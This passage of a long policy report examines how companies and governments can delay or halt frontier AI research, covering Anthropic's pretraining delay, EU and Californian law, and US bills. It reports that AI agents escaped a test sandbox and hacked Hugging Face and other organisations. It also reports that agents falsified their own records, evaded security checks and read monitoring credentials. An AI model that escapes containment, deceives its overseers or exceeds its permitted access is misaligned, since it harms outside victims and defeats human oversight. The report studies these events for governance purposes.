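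California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, may already have some of the answers, because the agreement required OpenAI to give his office the contract promptly and to notify it before making any material change to the committee's authority. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and disputes go to San Francisco Superior Court, where Bonta filed his lawsuit over the break-in. The OpenAI Foundation is already a defendant there. If Bonta believes its committee had the power to stop the July tests, he could ask the court to decide what the approval right covers.

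## Anthropic's delay of its next model

OpenAI stopped research after its agents had attacked another company, but its main rival, Anthropic, has delayed research without such an incident. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but argued that developers need to slow down enough to build AI safely.

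No court or regulator ordered the delay, and Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted it. A delay like this can make sense even if nobody is at fault. It is less clear how much good six weeks will do, or whether anyone could make Anthropic wait longer.

### What Anthropic put off and what continues

Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns general knowledge and skills from an enormous amount of data. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, the company mainly wanted time to protect the new model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

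Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to security, alignment and monitoring, and is now moving more than 100 others. The company has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Before using a major algorithmic change in training, it also assesses whether the change is safe and leaves the model easy to monitor. Senator Blumenthal had pressed OpenAI about a design choice of that kind in Astra.

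Amodei announced two other restrictions. Anthropic is holding back the general release of some new frontier models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse improve. It will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei calls this wait an experiment.

Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and that staff can use a new model for security and alignment work as soon as the company approves it for internal use. Customers lost little that they already had, since Anthropic had released its latest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

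The hold on releases is an ordinary product control, but the other two measures restrict research, including research with models that Anthropic may never sell. OpenAI lacked this kind of restraint in July. But neither measure would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. The agents involved were taking a test of hacking ability, which a developer could reasonably class as safety work, so the test would probably have been exempt from a 14-day wait.

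### Anthropic's own agents

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations but declined to name them. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that staff found the cases by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. If each break-in came from a single run, that is about one run in 47,000. The rate is low, but a company testing on this scale will encounter even rare failures fairly quickly.

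Amodei's statement that no incident prompted the delay can still be true, since it concerns a decision about one training run, four months after the disclosure. But the July cases must be part of the background. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September, Amodei (2026) listed loss of control among the main risks of AI and wrote that "the last few months" had convinced him that capabilities had to advance more slowly. His first reason was how fast AI had been improving since the summer.

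A company can begin a precautionary delay before anyone is hurt, but such a delay has no obvious end. OpenAI could resume training in October once it had closed the gap that had let an agent reach the internet. Anthropic has no single fault to repair, so its delay ends when the company decides that its security and alignment are good enough.

### The commitment to pause that Anthropic dropped in February

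Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that commitment, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic instead promised safeguards, public plans and regular risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as a move from a binary trigger to more flexible responses.

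The reason Anthropic gave was that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense to make "unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

Nine months later, Anthropic delayed a training run on its own. Kaplan had objected to promising a pause in advance, not to pausing at all, so the delay contradicts his position less than it seems to. Anthropic was no longer obliged to pause, but it still could. The February argument is also much stronger against a long pause than a short one. A developer that stops for two years may well become unable to compete, but one that stops for six weeks should remain close to its rivals.

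The events of 2026 also weaken the assumption that rivals carry on when one developer pauses. OpenAI paused some of its own training in August without losing its place among the leading developers. When Amodei committed Anthropic in a September essay to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would do so too, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). But letting in evaluators is a much smaller step than stopping a training run, so this is only modest evidence that a competitor would match a pause.

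Critics of the February change wanted the rule because it did not depend on how the company's leaders felt at the time. The rule was weaker than it sounds, since Anthropic judged for itself whether its safeguards were adequate and could rewrite the policy, as it did. But breaking or deleting a written promise at least attracts attention. The remaining assurance is Amodei's looser statement in November that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei does not explain why he thinks Anthropic would find out in time, or why it would then stop.

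### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Some of the pressure to slow down came from employees. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted to the break-in, staff at the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,300 by September, according to Fortune (2026).

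The signers warned that the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask their employers to stop anything. Their request to the government reflects the same worry as Anthropic's February policy. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) summarised the shared view that no lab can risk slowing down alone.

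According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Amodei signed the letter himself, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed it by the next day, so it would be misleading to call it a revolt. An executive gives up little by signing a request to the government, because the company doesn't have to change its own plans until the government acts.

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced that he was leaving and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Four days later, Amodei published his first essay on pacing. The timing suggests that Coxon's posts had some effect, though Amodei may already have been writing the essay, since it proposed detailed policies.

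Staff have no formal power to halt a training run, but Anthropic depends on them more than most companies do. In the November essay, Amodei wrote that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. By his account, those companies then take more interest in the practice. By the same reasoning, Anthropic has to worry that researchers who joined because it is careful will leave if it stops being careful.

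### What a six-week delay achieves

The day after Amodei announced the delay, Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

The group reached this figure with its own computer model of AI progress, which simulates how research speeds up as AI does more of it. The group assumed that Anthropic would start pretraining six weeks late but continue its other research. This assumption probably explains why the effect is so small. Researchers can keep finding better methods during the six weeks and use them when the run begins, so most of the progress is postponed rather than lost. Lifland added that the simulation probably underestimates the delay slightly.

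The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the same simulation. If Anthropic kept it up while AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

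A repeated wait has a larger effect than the one-time pretraining delay because it slows the feedback between each model and the next. But Anthropic has promised the 14-day wait only as an experiment, so it may not last long enough to have the estimated effect.

All of these numbers depend on a simulation of something that has never happened, and Lifland describes the results for the longer wait as medians of wide distributions. The AI Futures Project wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States negotiates with China, and it believes that making the risks very small would take many years. Its low estimate fits that position, but the reasoning behind the estimate is plausible whether or not one supports a long pause.

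Amodei had defended the length of the delay in advance. He called six weeks "very substantial in a race" in which the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and the main Chinese developers are rarely more than six to 12 months behind. This claim is about Anthropic's competitive position. It can be true even if the delay does almost nothing to postpone dangerous AI, because a company can give up much of its lead while the field as a whole barely slows.

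Anthropic's stated purpose offers a better defence of the delay. Thieves cannot steal weights that do not exist yet, so it makes sense to finish the security work before training starts, even if the delay does not postpone dangerous capabilities at all. On this view, the delay should be judged by how much more secure the company is in January. The defence is weaker for alignment, because nobody can list what is needed to make a model share human values in the way Anthropic can list the servers it needs to secure.

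It is uncertain how much progress Anthropic makes in six weeks. METR reported on 5 November that AI development at Anthropic, judged by test scores, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI models. At that rate, Anthropic would now make about as much progress in six weeks as it used to make in 12. But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so outsiders cannot check the figure.

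### Who at Anthropic can impose or lift a delay

As chief executive, Amodei can delay a training run, and he can restart it unless the board objects. It is unclear whether the board had any part in the November decision.

The board has the legal authority to overrule or replace him. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the members of the board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Neither is an AI researcher, so they would depend on Anthropic's staff or outside evaluators to tell them when a run was too risky to begin.

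The Long-Term Benefit Trust sits above the board. Anthropic describes it as an independent body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Its special class of shares lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors, but it does not run the company or set its strategy, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that it cannot dismiss Amodei directly. To stop a training run against his wishes, the trustees would have to persuade the directors or replace enough of them. That could block a plan to resume pretraining too early in January, but it would be much too slow to stop an agent that had just escaped.

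The responsible scaling officer is in charge of carrying out Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the October 2024 version, the officer's duties included approving decisions to train or deploy a model based on its capabilities and safeguards. On paper, this was the nearest thing at Anthropic to a veto over research held by one named person. But the officer applied the policy, which since February has contained no threshold at which training must stop. Kaplan, who took the post in 2024, is also a co-founder and publicly defended dropping the pause, so he is not very independent of the people whose plans he would veto.

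Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November changed shareholders' voting rights more than it changed any of these powers. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic told investors that the trust would continue to elect most of the board. A new share, held by a company owned by the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, each founder has one vote on how to use that share and a majority normally decides, so Amodei does not control it alone.

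Shareholders do not vote on when to train a model, so the founders' share gives them no direct power over a delay. Its main effect is to prevent investors who think a pause is wasting their money from electing a board to end it. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also weigh its stated mission and the people its conduct affects against shareholders' financial interests, which gives directors some legal protection if they approve an expensive delay.

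The arrangement protects the founders' judgement, whatever they decide. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, and regards the trust as a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to improve AI. A trustee who wanted to slow that work would oppose both the company's business plan and its chief executive.

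### Who can check that Anthropic is waiting

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. The post also gives one good reason to believe in the delay. Anthropic had already told investors in an October filing that it had put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month", and a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. The 14-day wait is harder to verify because it depends on how Anthropic itself separates safety work from capabilities research.

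Outside evaluators might notice if a run started early or if staff broke the 14-day rule. According to Mother Jones, six people from METR are getting access to Anthropic's offices and research teams much like that of its own employees. Mowshowitz believes the labs have not fully delivered the access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. The METR arrangement also depends on company policy, so Anthropic could withdraw it.

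Amodei has compared such evaluators to the examiners who oversee banks. Karpf (2026) replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank examiners are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. If METR's staff found that Anthropic had resumed training before its security was ready, they could object, but they could not fine the company or order it to stop.

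## What European and American law lets a government stop

Some governments have at least part of the enforcement power that METR lacks. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 place duties on companies that develop the most advanced models, and members of Congress have proposed several more laws.

The July break-in is a useful test of all these laws. The agents, most of them running on a model that OpenAI never planned to sell, took source code and credentials but injured nobody. OpenAI staff had seen agents on the internet in late May, and by 20 July the company had evidence that its own agents were responsible. Whether a law would have required OpenAI to report this, allowed a fine, or let an official stop the tests depends largely on how that law defines an incident and when its duties begin.

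### What developers must report in Europe

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures could do large-scale harm across the EU. Their providers must assess and reduce those risks and protect the models and the computers they run on. Providers must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

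Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, an incident is serious if it leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The break-in does not fit any of these easily. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, which a regulator might or might not regard as serious harm to property. EU law also treats data protection as a fundamental right. The agents obtained credentials for the company's databases, but the only customer content they are known to have opened was five datasets.

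OpenAI has also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which is more specific. The code gives signatories five days to report cybersecurity breaches and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. If the five days ran from 20 July, OpenAI had until 25 July.

A formal duty to report would have made little difference by then. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their incidents before announcing them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. A report in late May or June would have been far more useful, because the attack had not yet happened. But the agents had then done no known harm to anyone outside the company, and the Act's definition of an incident depends on harm.

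The German website that OpenAI's agents used as a message board raises the same difficulty. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI filed an incident report about it but would not say when the report arrived. The Next Web points out that nobody has shown measurable harm, so it is unclear which deadline applied. OpenAI may have reported more than it had to, or reported late.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

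Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate breaches, order corrective measures or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The enforcement unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

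The Commission normally begins by asking for documents. If these don't show whether a developer has complied, the AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint outside experts to do so. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can ask the developer about internal tests and safeguards before requesting access to the model and its source code. A company that refuses the Commission risks a fine, whereas METR had to negotiate for everything it saw at OpenAI.

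The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $300 million. The same ceiling applies to a developer that gives the Commission incomplete information or refuses to take corrective measures.

*Article 93* lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict sales of a model, withdraw it or recall it. These are product controls, so they would not have affected the main model. The power applies to the model that caused the concern, so it would also be hard to justify withdrawing GPT-5.6 Sol from European customers because of what a different model did in a test.

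The Commission can also request "mitigation measures" if an evaluation reveals a serious and substantiated systemic risk. Nothing in Article 93 limits these measures to products, so the Commission could arguably ask a developer to suspend its hacking tests until it had repaired the sandbox. This is the nearest thing in the Act to a power to stop research. But the Commission has to evaluate the model first, which would take far longer than the two and a half days the agents spent inside Hugging Face. The Commission could perhaps have prevented a restart if it had heard about the problem in May.

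The code of practice restricts development more directly. Developers that sign it promise to continue developing a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, but they make that judgement themselves, much as OpenAI does under its Preparedness Framework.

### The dispute over research and testing

All these powers depend on the Act applying, and Article 2 contains two exemptions for research. One covers models that a developer creates and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The other covers any research, testing or development before a model goes on the market or into service. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, is dated 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Both exemptions remain in the amended text, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 2*.

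Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting rules, because OpenAI was testing an unreleased model internally. He calls the gap structural because developers run their most demanding tests before a model reaches the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports his reading. It excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market, and OpenAI described the main model as an internal-only research prototype.

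A Commission official takes the opposite view, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official accepts that the rules do not apply during testing, but says they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. On this reading, the Act covers OpenAI's test because of the attack on Hugging Face.

The official's position makes practical sense. Lawmakers have reason to leave experiments alone when only the people running them are at risk, but that reason disappears when an experiment leads to an attack on someone else. The position is much harder to find in the text of the Act, where the exemption for testing ends when a developer places a model on the market or puts it into service. The Act defines both as forms of supply, and an agent that breaks into a company's servers has not been supplied to anyone in the ordinary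 sense of the word.

Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which is a possible argument for applying the Act here. The agents did attack real systems, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial that a developer runs outside a laboratory or simulated environment to gather data and check that a system complies with the Act. OpenAI was trying to run its test inside a simulated environment. The argument is somewhat stronger for the restart on 7 July, when OpenAI had recent evidence that its environment leaked, but an accidental escape still does not fit the definition well, because the definition describes planned trials.

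Pistillo (2025), of Apollo Research, concludes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that the Act arguably covers models that developers use only within their own companies, unless the use is purely scientific. He also concludes that testing a model before it enters internal use is arguably exempt. To separate scientific research from product development, he borrows from EU chemicals law, which treats research as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of a substance a year. Work aimed at improving a product or its manufacture is in a different category. He recognises that the comparison is imperfect, partly because some purely scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous.

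By those standards, OpenAI could not easily describe the ExploitGym runs as pure science. It launched thousands of agents at once, did not keep them under control, and was measuring models' abilities in a programme that leads to products. It can still rely on the separate exemption for testing. To overcome that exemption, the Commission would have to show that OpenAI had already put the main model into use inside the company. Some researchers did use it, but the Act counts a company's own use only if it occurs "in the Union", and there is no public evidence that anyone used the prototype in Europe.

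The Commission has a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol. METR attributed about 5% of the 700 agents in the attack, or roughly 35, to that model. OpenAI released Sol to the public in July, and if Sol had reached European customers before the 11th, it was no longer awaiting release. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a special version with fewer safeguards. However, the Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat everything a developer builds from the same large pretraining run as one model, so changing the safeguards would not create a new one.

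The duty to assess systemic risks also covers risks from a model's development. People familiar with the Commission's plans said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. This theory is better than the official's because the Commission would not have to argue that an escape is a kind of product launch. It could say that OpenAI sold Sol in Europe and therefore had to consider what Sol might do in tests.

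Timing is another obstacle to a fine, because the attack took place about three weeks before the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August. OpenAI would surely object to a penalty for conduct that carried no penalty at the time. That objection would not apply to a failure that continued after 2 August, such as an inadequate risk assessment or an incomplete answer to the Commission.

### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

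The Commission first used its new powers shortly before 9 September, when Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that the Commission had asked some unnamed developers about security, safety and copyright. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had hacked outside organisations.

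Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Office had asked about security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether developers run models in environments that the models cannot escape.

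On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the assessment was still under way on 6 December. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

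The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU. If they had, that would help it show an effect on the European market, but would not settle whether the testing exemption applies. Anthropic's case depends on similar facts. Its models attacked three organisations during tests, and the Commission will find it much easier to apply the law if those models were already on sale in Europe.

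Formal proceedings would cause the Commission some political trouble, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. A company could also challenge a fine in the EU's courts, which might adopt the narrow reading. But even a loss would be useful, because lawmakers would then know they have to change the text if they want it to cover escapes.

### California's SB 53

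California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, avoids the main European problem because its duties do not depend on a sale. It covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a "frontier model", which is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. OpenAI described its prototype as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the prototype almost certainly qualifies. The law also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to manage catastrophic risks from the "internal use" of their models. Pistillo notes that the EU's Act has no equally explicit rule.

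The difficulty is the definition of a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
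2. A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

OpenAI lost control of its models in July, but SB 53 did not require it to report that as a loss of control because nobody died or was injured. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, and the damage in July was far smaller.

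Only the rule on deception might have applied. METR found that some agents had falsified entries in their own records. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, agents also evaded automated security checks at both companies and read 956 secrets stored inside OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert. The law exempts evaluations designed to bring out this kind of deception, but ExploitGym tested hacking ability and did not call for agents to deceive OpenAI.

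The remaining question is whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. California could argue that agents able to coordinate, hide their actions and break into a well-defended company might do the same to a power grid. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to pass a test, and that breaking into a software platform is very different from killing 50 people. The state's argument is better, because the law applies to conduct that reveals a higher future risk, even if no harm has occurred. But the argument is uncertain enough that a company's lawyers could advise against reporting.

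If SB 53 required OpenAI to report the break-in, the deadline was 4 August, 15 days after OpenAI found the stolen credentials. OpenAI had publicly announced the attack by then, but that is not the same as reporting it to the state. Reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law, so OpenAI could have filed one without the public knowing.

Only California's attorney general can seek a penalty, of up to $1 million for each violation. OpenAI could face one if it failed to report a critical safety incident, made a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or broke its own published safety framework. The attorney general's best chance of winning a fine over the July tests is to show that OpenAI broke its framework, because that would not require proving that the break-in met the definition of an incident. But OpenAI writes the framework, and a violation is harder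 to establish if the commitments in it are vague.

SB 53 gives no official the power to halt a test or a training run. Such an order would have to come under other state law, like the Unfair Competition Law, which the attorney general has used to sue OpenAI. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers, before training a model, to have the means to shut it down fully, and would have let the attorney general seek injunctions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting, among other things, that it singled out large models regardless of how risky their uses were.

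Supporters of SB 53 can fairly say that it obtains information about internal research with little burden on developers, and that it protects certain employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks. That protection might matter to an on-call employee who disagrees with a decision to let a run continue. The law's main weakness is that it requires very little reporting of near misses. An agent that reaches the internet without permission but does no damage is an excellent warning, yet SB 53 does not require a report unless the agent also deceives the developer in a way the law covers.

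### Senator Hawley's liability bills

Congress has passed no comparable law. Members of both parties agree that AI needs more safeguards, but even narrow bills have failed, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). By early December, neither chamber was reported to have passed any of the bills discussed here. Bills that do not become law before this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

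Senator Hawley has backed two liability bills. He introduced the first, the AI LEAD Act, with the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law. People harmed by a defective design or a missing warning could sue the developer, as could federal and state attorneys general. He announced the second bill, on reckless design and deployment, in September 2026, the day before his hearing.

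The LEAD Act would help most in cases like the deaths linked to ChatGPT, because families would no longer have to argue about whether a chatbot is a product. It would also give them a federal claim in states with weak liability laws. One objection is that the cost of lawsuits over ordinary mistakes could make small developers give up, while OpenAI could afford to defend itself.

Neither bill fits the July facts very well. At the September hearing, Hawley described the break-in as the sort of failure that would lead to recalls or lawsuits in other industries, according to Krishnan. But OpenAI had not sold the main model to anyone, so it had nothing to recall. Product liability traditionally covers things that a company sells or distributes, and OpenAI could argue that it had done neither with a private prototype. The recklessness bill may be more useful because OpenAI designed the agents and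 put them to work, but Hugging Face would still need evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew.

Neither bill would have required OpenAI to tell a regulator about the agents in May, or let anyone stop the run on 27 June.

### Testing by the federal government

Hawley and Blumenthal proposed more direct control in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy and require developers of the most advanced systems to take part. The department could demand code, training data and model weights. A company that refused could not deploy its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

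The advantage of this bill is that officials could test a model before an accident and without waiting for an invitation. Critics can reasonably ask whether the department could hire enough experts, and whether giving it copies of the weights would create another target for thieves.

If the bill had been law in July, officials might have been able to demand information about the main model. But the ban applies to deployment, meaning giving people outside the company access to a system. OpenAI could have kept running the model in its own laboratory as long as it cooperated with the department. The July tests could therefore still have taken place, although government testers might have warned OpenAI about how its agents behaved.

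OpenAI wants the national rules it has requested to depend on a model's capabilities, according to Business Standard. Unlike a rule about deployment, a capability threshold could cover an unreleased model. Whether it would in practice depends on when the developer has to test for that capability and report the result, since a company that tests only before release would learn too late that its model had crossed the threshold.

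### The Sanders and Casar bill

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, announced a bill that would ban developing or deploying "superintelligent AI". It would also pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Greg Casar, who had led the House Democrats' questions to OpenAI, agreed to sponsor the House version.

Sanders argues that it is irresponsible to let companies make more advanced products when their leaders admit that they do not fully understand the technology. Under every other law described here, officials must discover an escape, prove that it met a definition and then persuade someone to act. His bill would instead bar the work until the rules were ready.

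This is the only proposal that might clearly have stopped the research behind the July attack. The main model was still in training while its agents were improvising message boards, and a pause in advanced development would presumably have covered that training. It is less certain that the pause would have covered ExploitGym, because a developer could describe a hacking test as safety work on an existing model, and a sensible pause would have to allow some safety work. The regulator would need to set conditions for testing as well as training.

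The bill's breadth is also the main argument against it. A pause without a fixed end could last for years if Congress failed to fund the regulator or its members could not agree on rules. Supporters could reduce that risk by giving the regulator a deadline, but then the pause might end before anyone knew how to make the research safe. The pause would also stop careful developers along with careless ones, and it would not bind companies in China. The bill is very unlikely to become law while Trump can veto it.

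### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates criticised the draft as too weak, partly because the people who evaluate models would not need a licence. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called this part "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

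There is a good argument for involving a judge. A government that can block any model on its own could use safety as an excuse to punish a company it dislikes or protect one it favours. A court would require evidence and give the developer a chance to reply. It could also give officials a legitimate way to act against a developer that refuses to stop. No federal law now provides one specifically for AI.

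The draft would almost certainly not have stopped the tests before the restart or after the attack, mainly because of the word "imminent". On 7 July, before the restart, the government would have had to show that the ExploitGym agents were about to cause a catastrophe. Even with full access to OpenAI's records, it could have shown only that they had escaped before and might do so again. After the attack, it could have pointed to a real victim, but the harm was modest and OpenAI was already ending the runs.

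A standard of serious and credible risk would be easier to meet, particularly if the court could order a short pause while experts examined the model. Courts already issue temporary orders on incomplete evidence in other fields. A court could order a pause by mistake, but a developer can recover from losing a few weeks of testing much more easily than the public can from a catastrophe.

### Strict liability in place of a veto

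Few of these laws would let an official stop research, but a large enough duty to pay for harm might have the same effect. A developer under strict liability has a reason to cancel any experiment whose expected harm exceeds its expected benefit, even if no regulator understands the experiment.

The economist Steven Shavell compared liability with regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works better when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, and it saves the cost of supervising companies that never cause harm. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for all the harm it might do, or might escape being sued.

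OpenAI knew more about its agents than any regulator, which favours liability. The other considerations favour regulation. If an experiment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $1 billion. A developer with $100 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $100 million, a tenth of the expected harm. It might therefore go ahead with an experiment that it would cancel if it had to pay for all the damage.

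A developer also has a considerable chance of avoiding a lawsuit. Hugging Face did not know at first whose agents had attacked it, and it has not sued OpenAI. A company may have good commercial reasons not to sue a developer it works with, and many victims of a future attack might never identify the model responsible.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award extra damages after a small accident if the same conduct could have led to a disaster too large for anyone to compensate. The break-in is close to the case he has in mind, since the agents could have done far more damage than they did. Extra damages would make OpenAI pay for some of the risk it took as well as the harm it did. They would be hard to calculate, because a jury would have to estimate the probability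 of an event that has never happened.

Weil also suggests requiring developers to carry liability insurance, which could make liability much more like a veto. If a company could not legally train or test an advanced model without insurance, an insurer could stop the work by refusing to cover it. It could also require working monitors before the first agent ran. To do this well, insurers would need access to internal research, and they have very little experience with pricing the risk of an escape. Some would probably refuse to cover safe research.

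The EU's new Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to software, and member countries have until 9 December 2026 to bring it into their national laws. It lets individuals claim for death, injury, damage to personal property and the loss of personal data, so a company like Hugging Face could not use it to recover its own losses. A developer also has a defence if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, which is the same gap that protects the July prototype under the AI Act.

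## Columbia, the Boeing 737 MAX and medical research halted after deaths

Few AI laws let an official stop an experiment, but American agencies have stopped medical experiments several times, usually after a volunteer died. Spaceflight and aviation accidents are more useful precedents for assigning blame. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up and two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, investigators had to decide how much to blame the machine and how much to blame the organisation behind it. They also saw far more of the evidence than anyone outside OpenAI has.

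### The foam that struck Columbia

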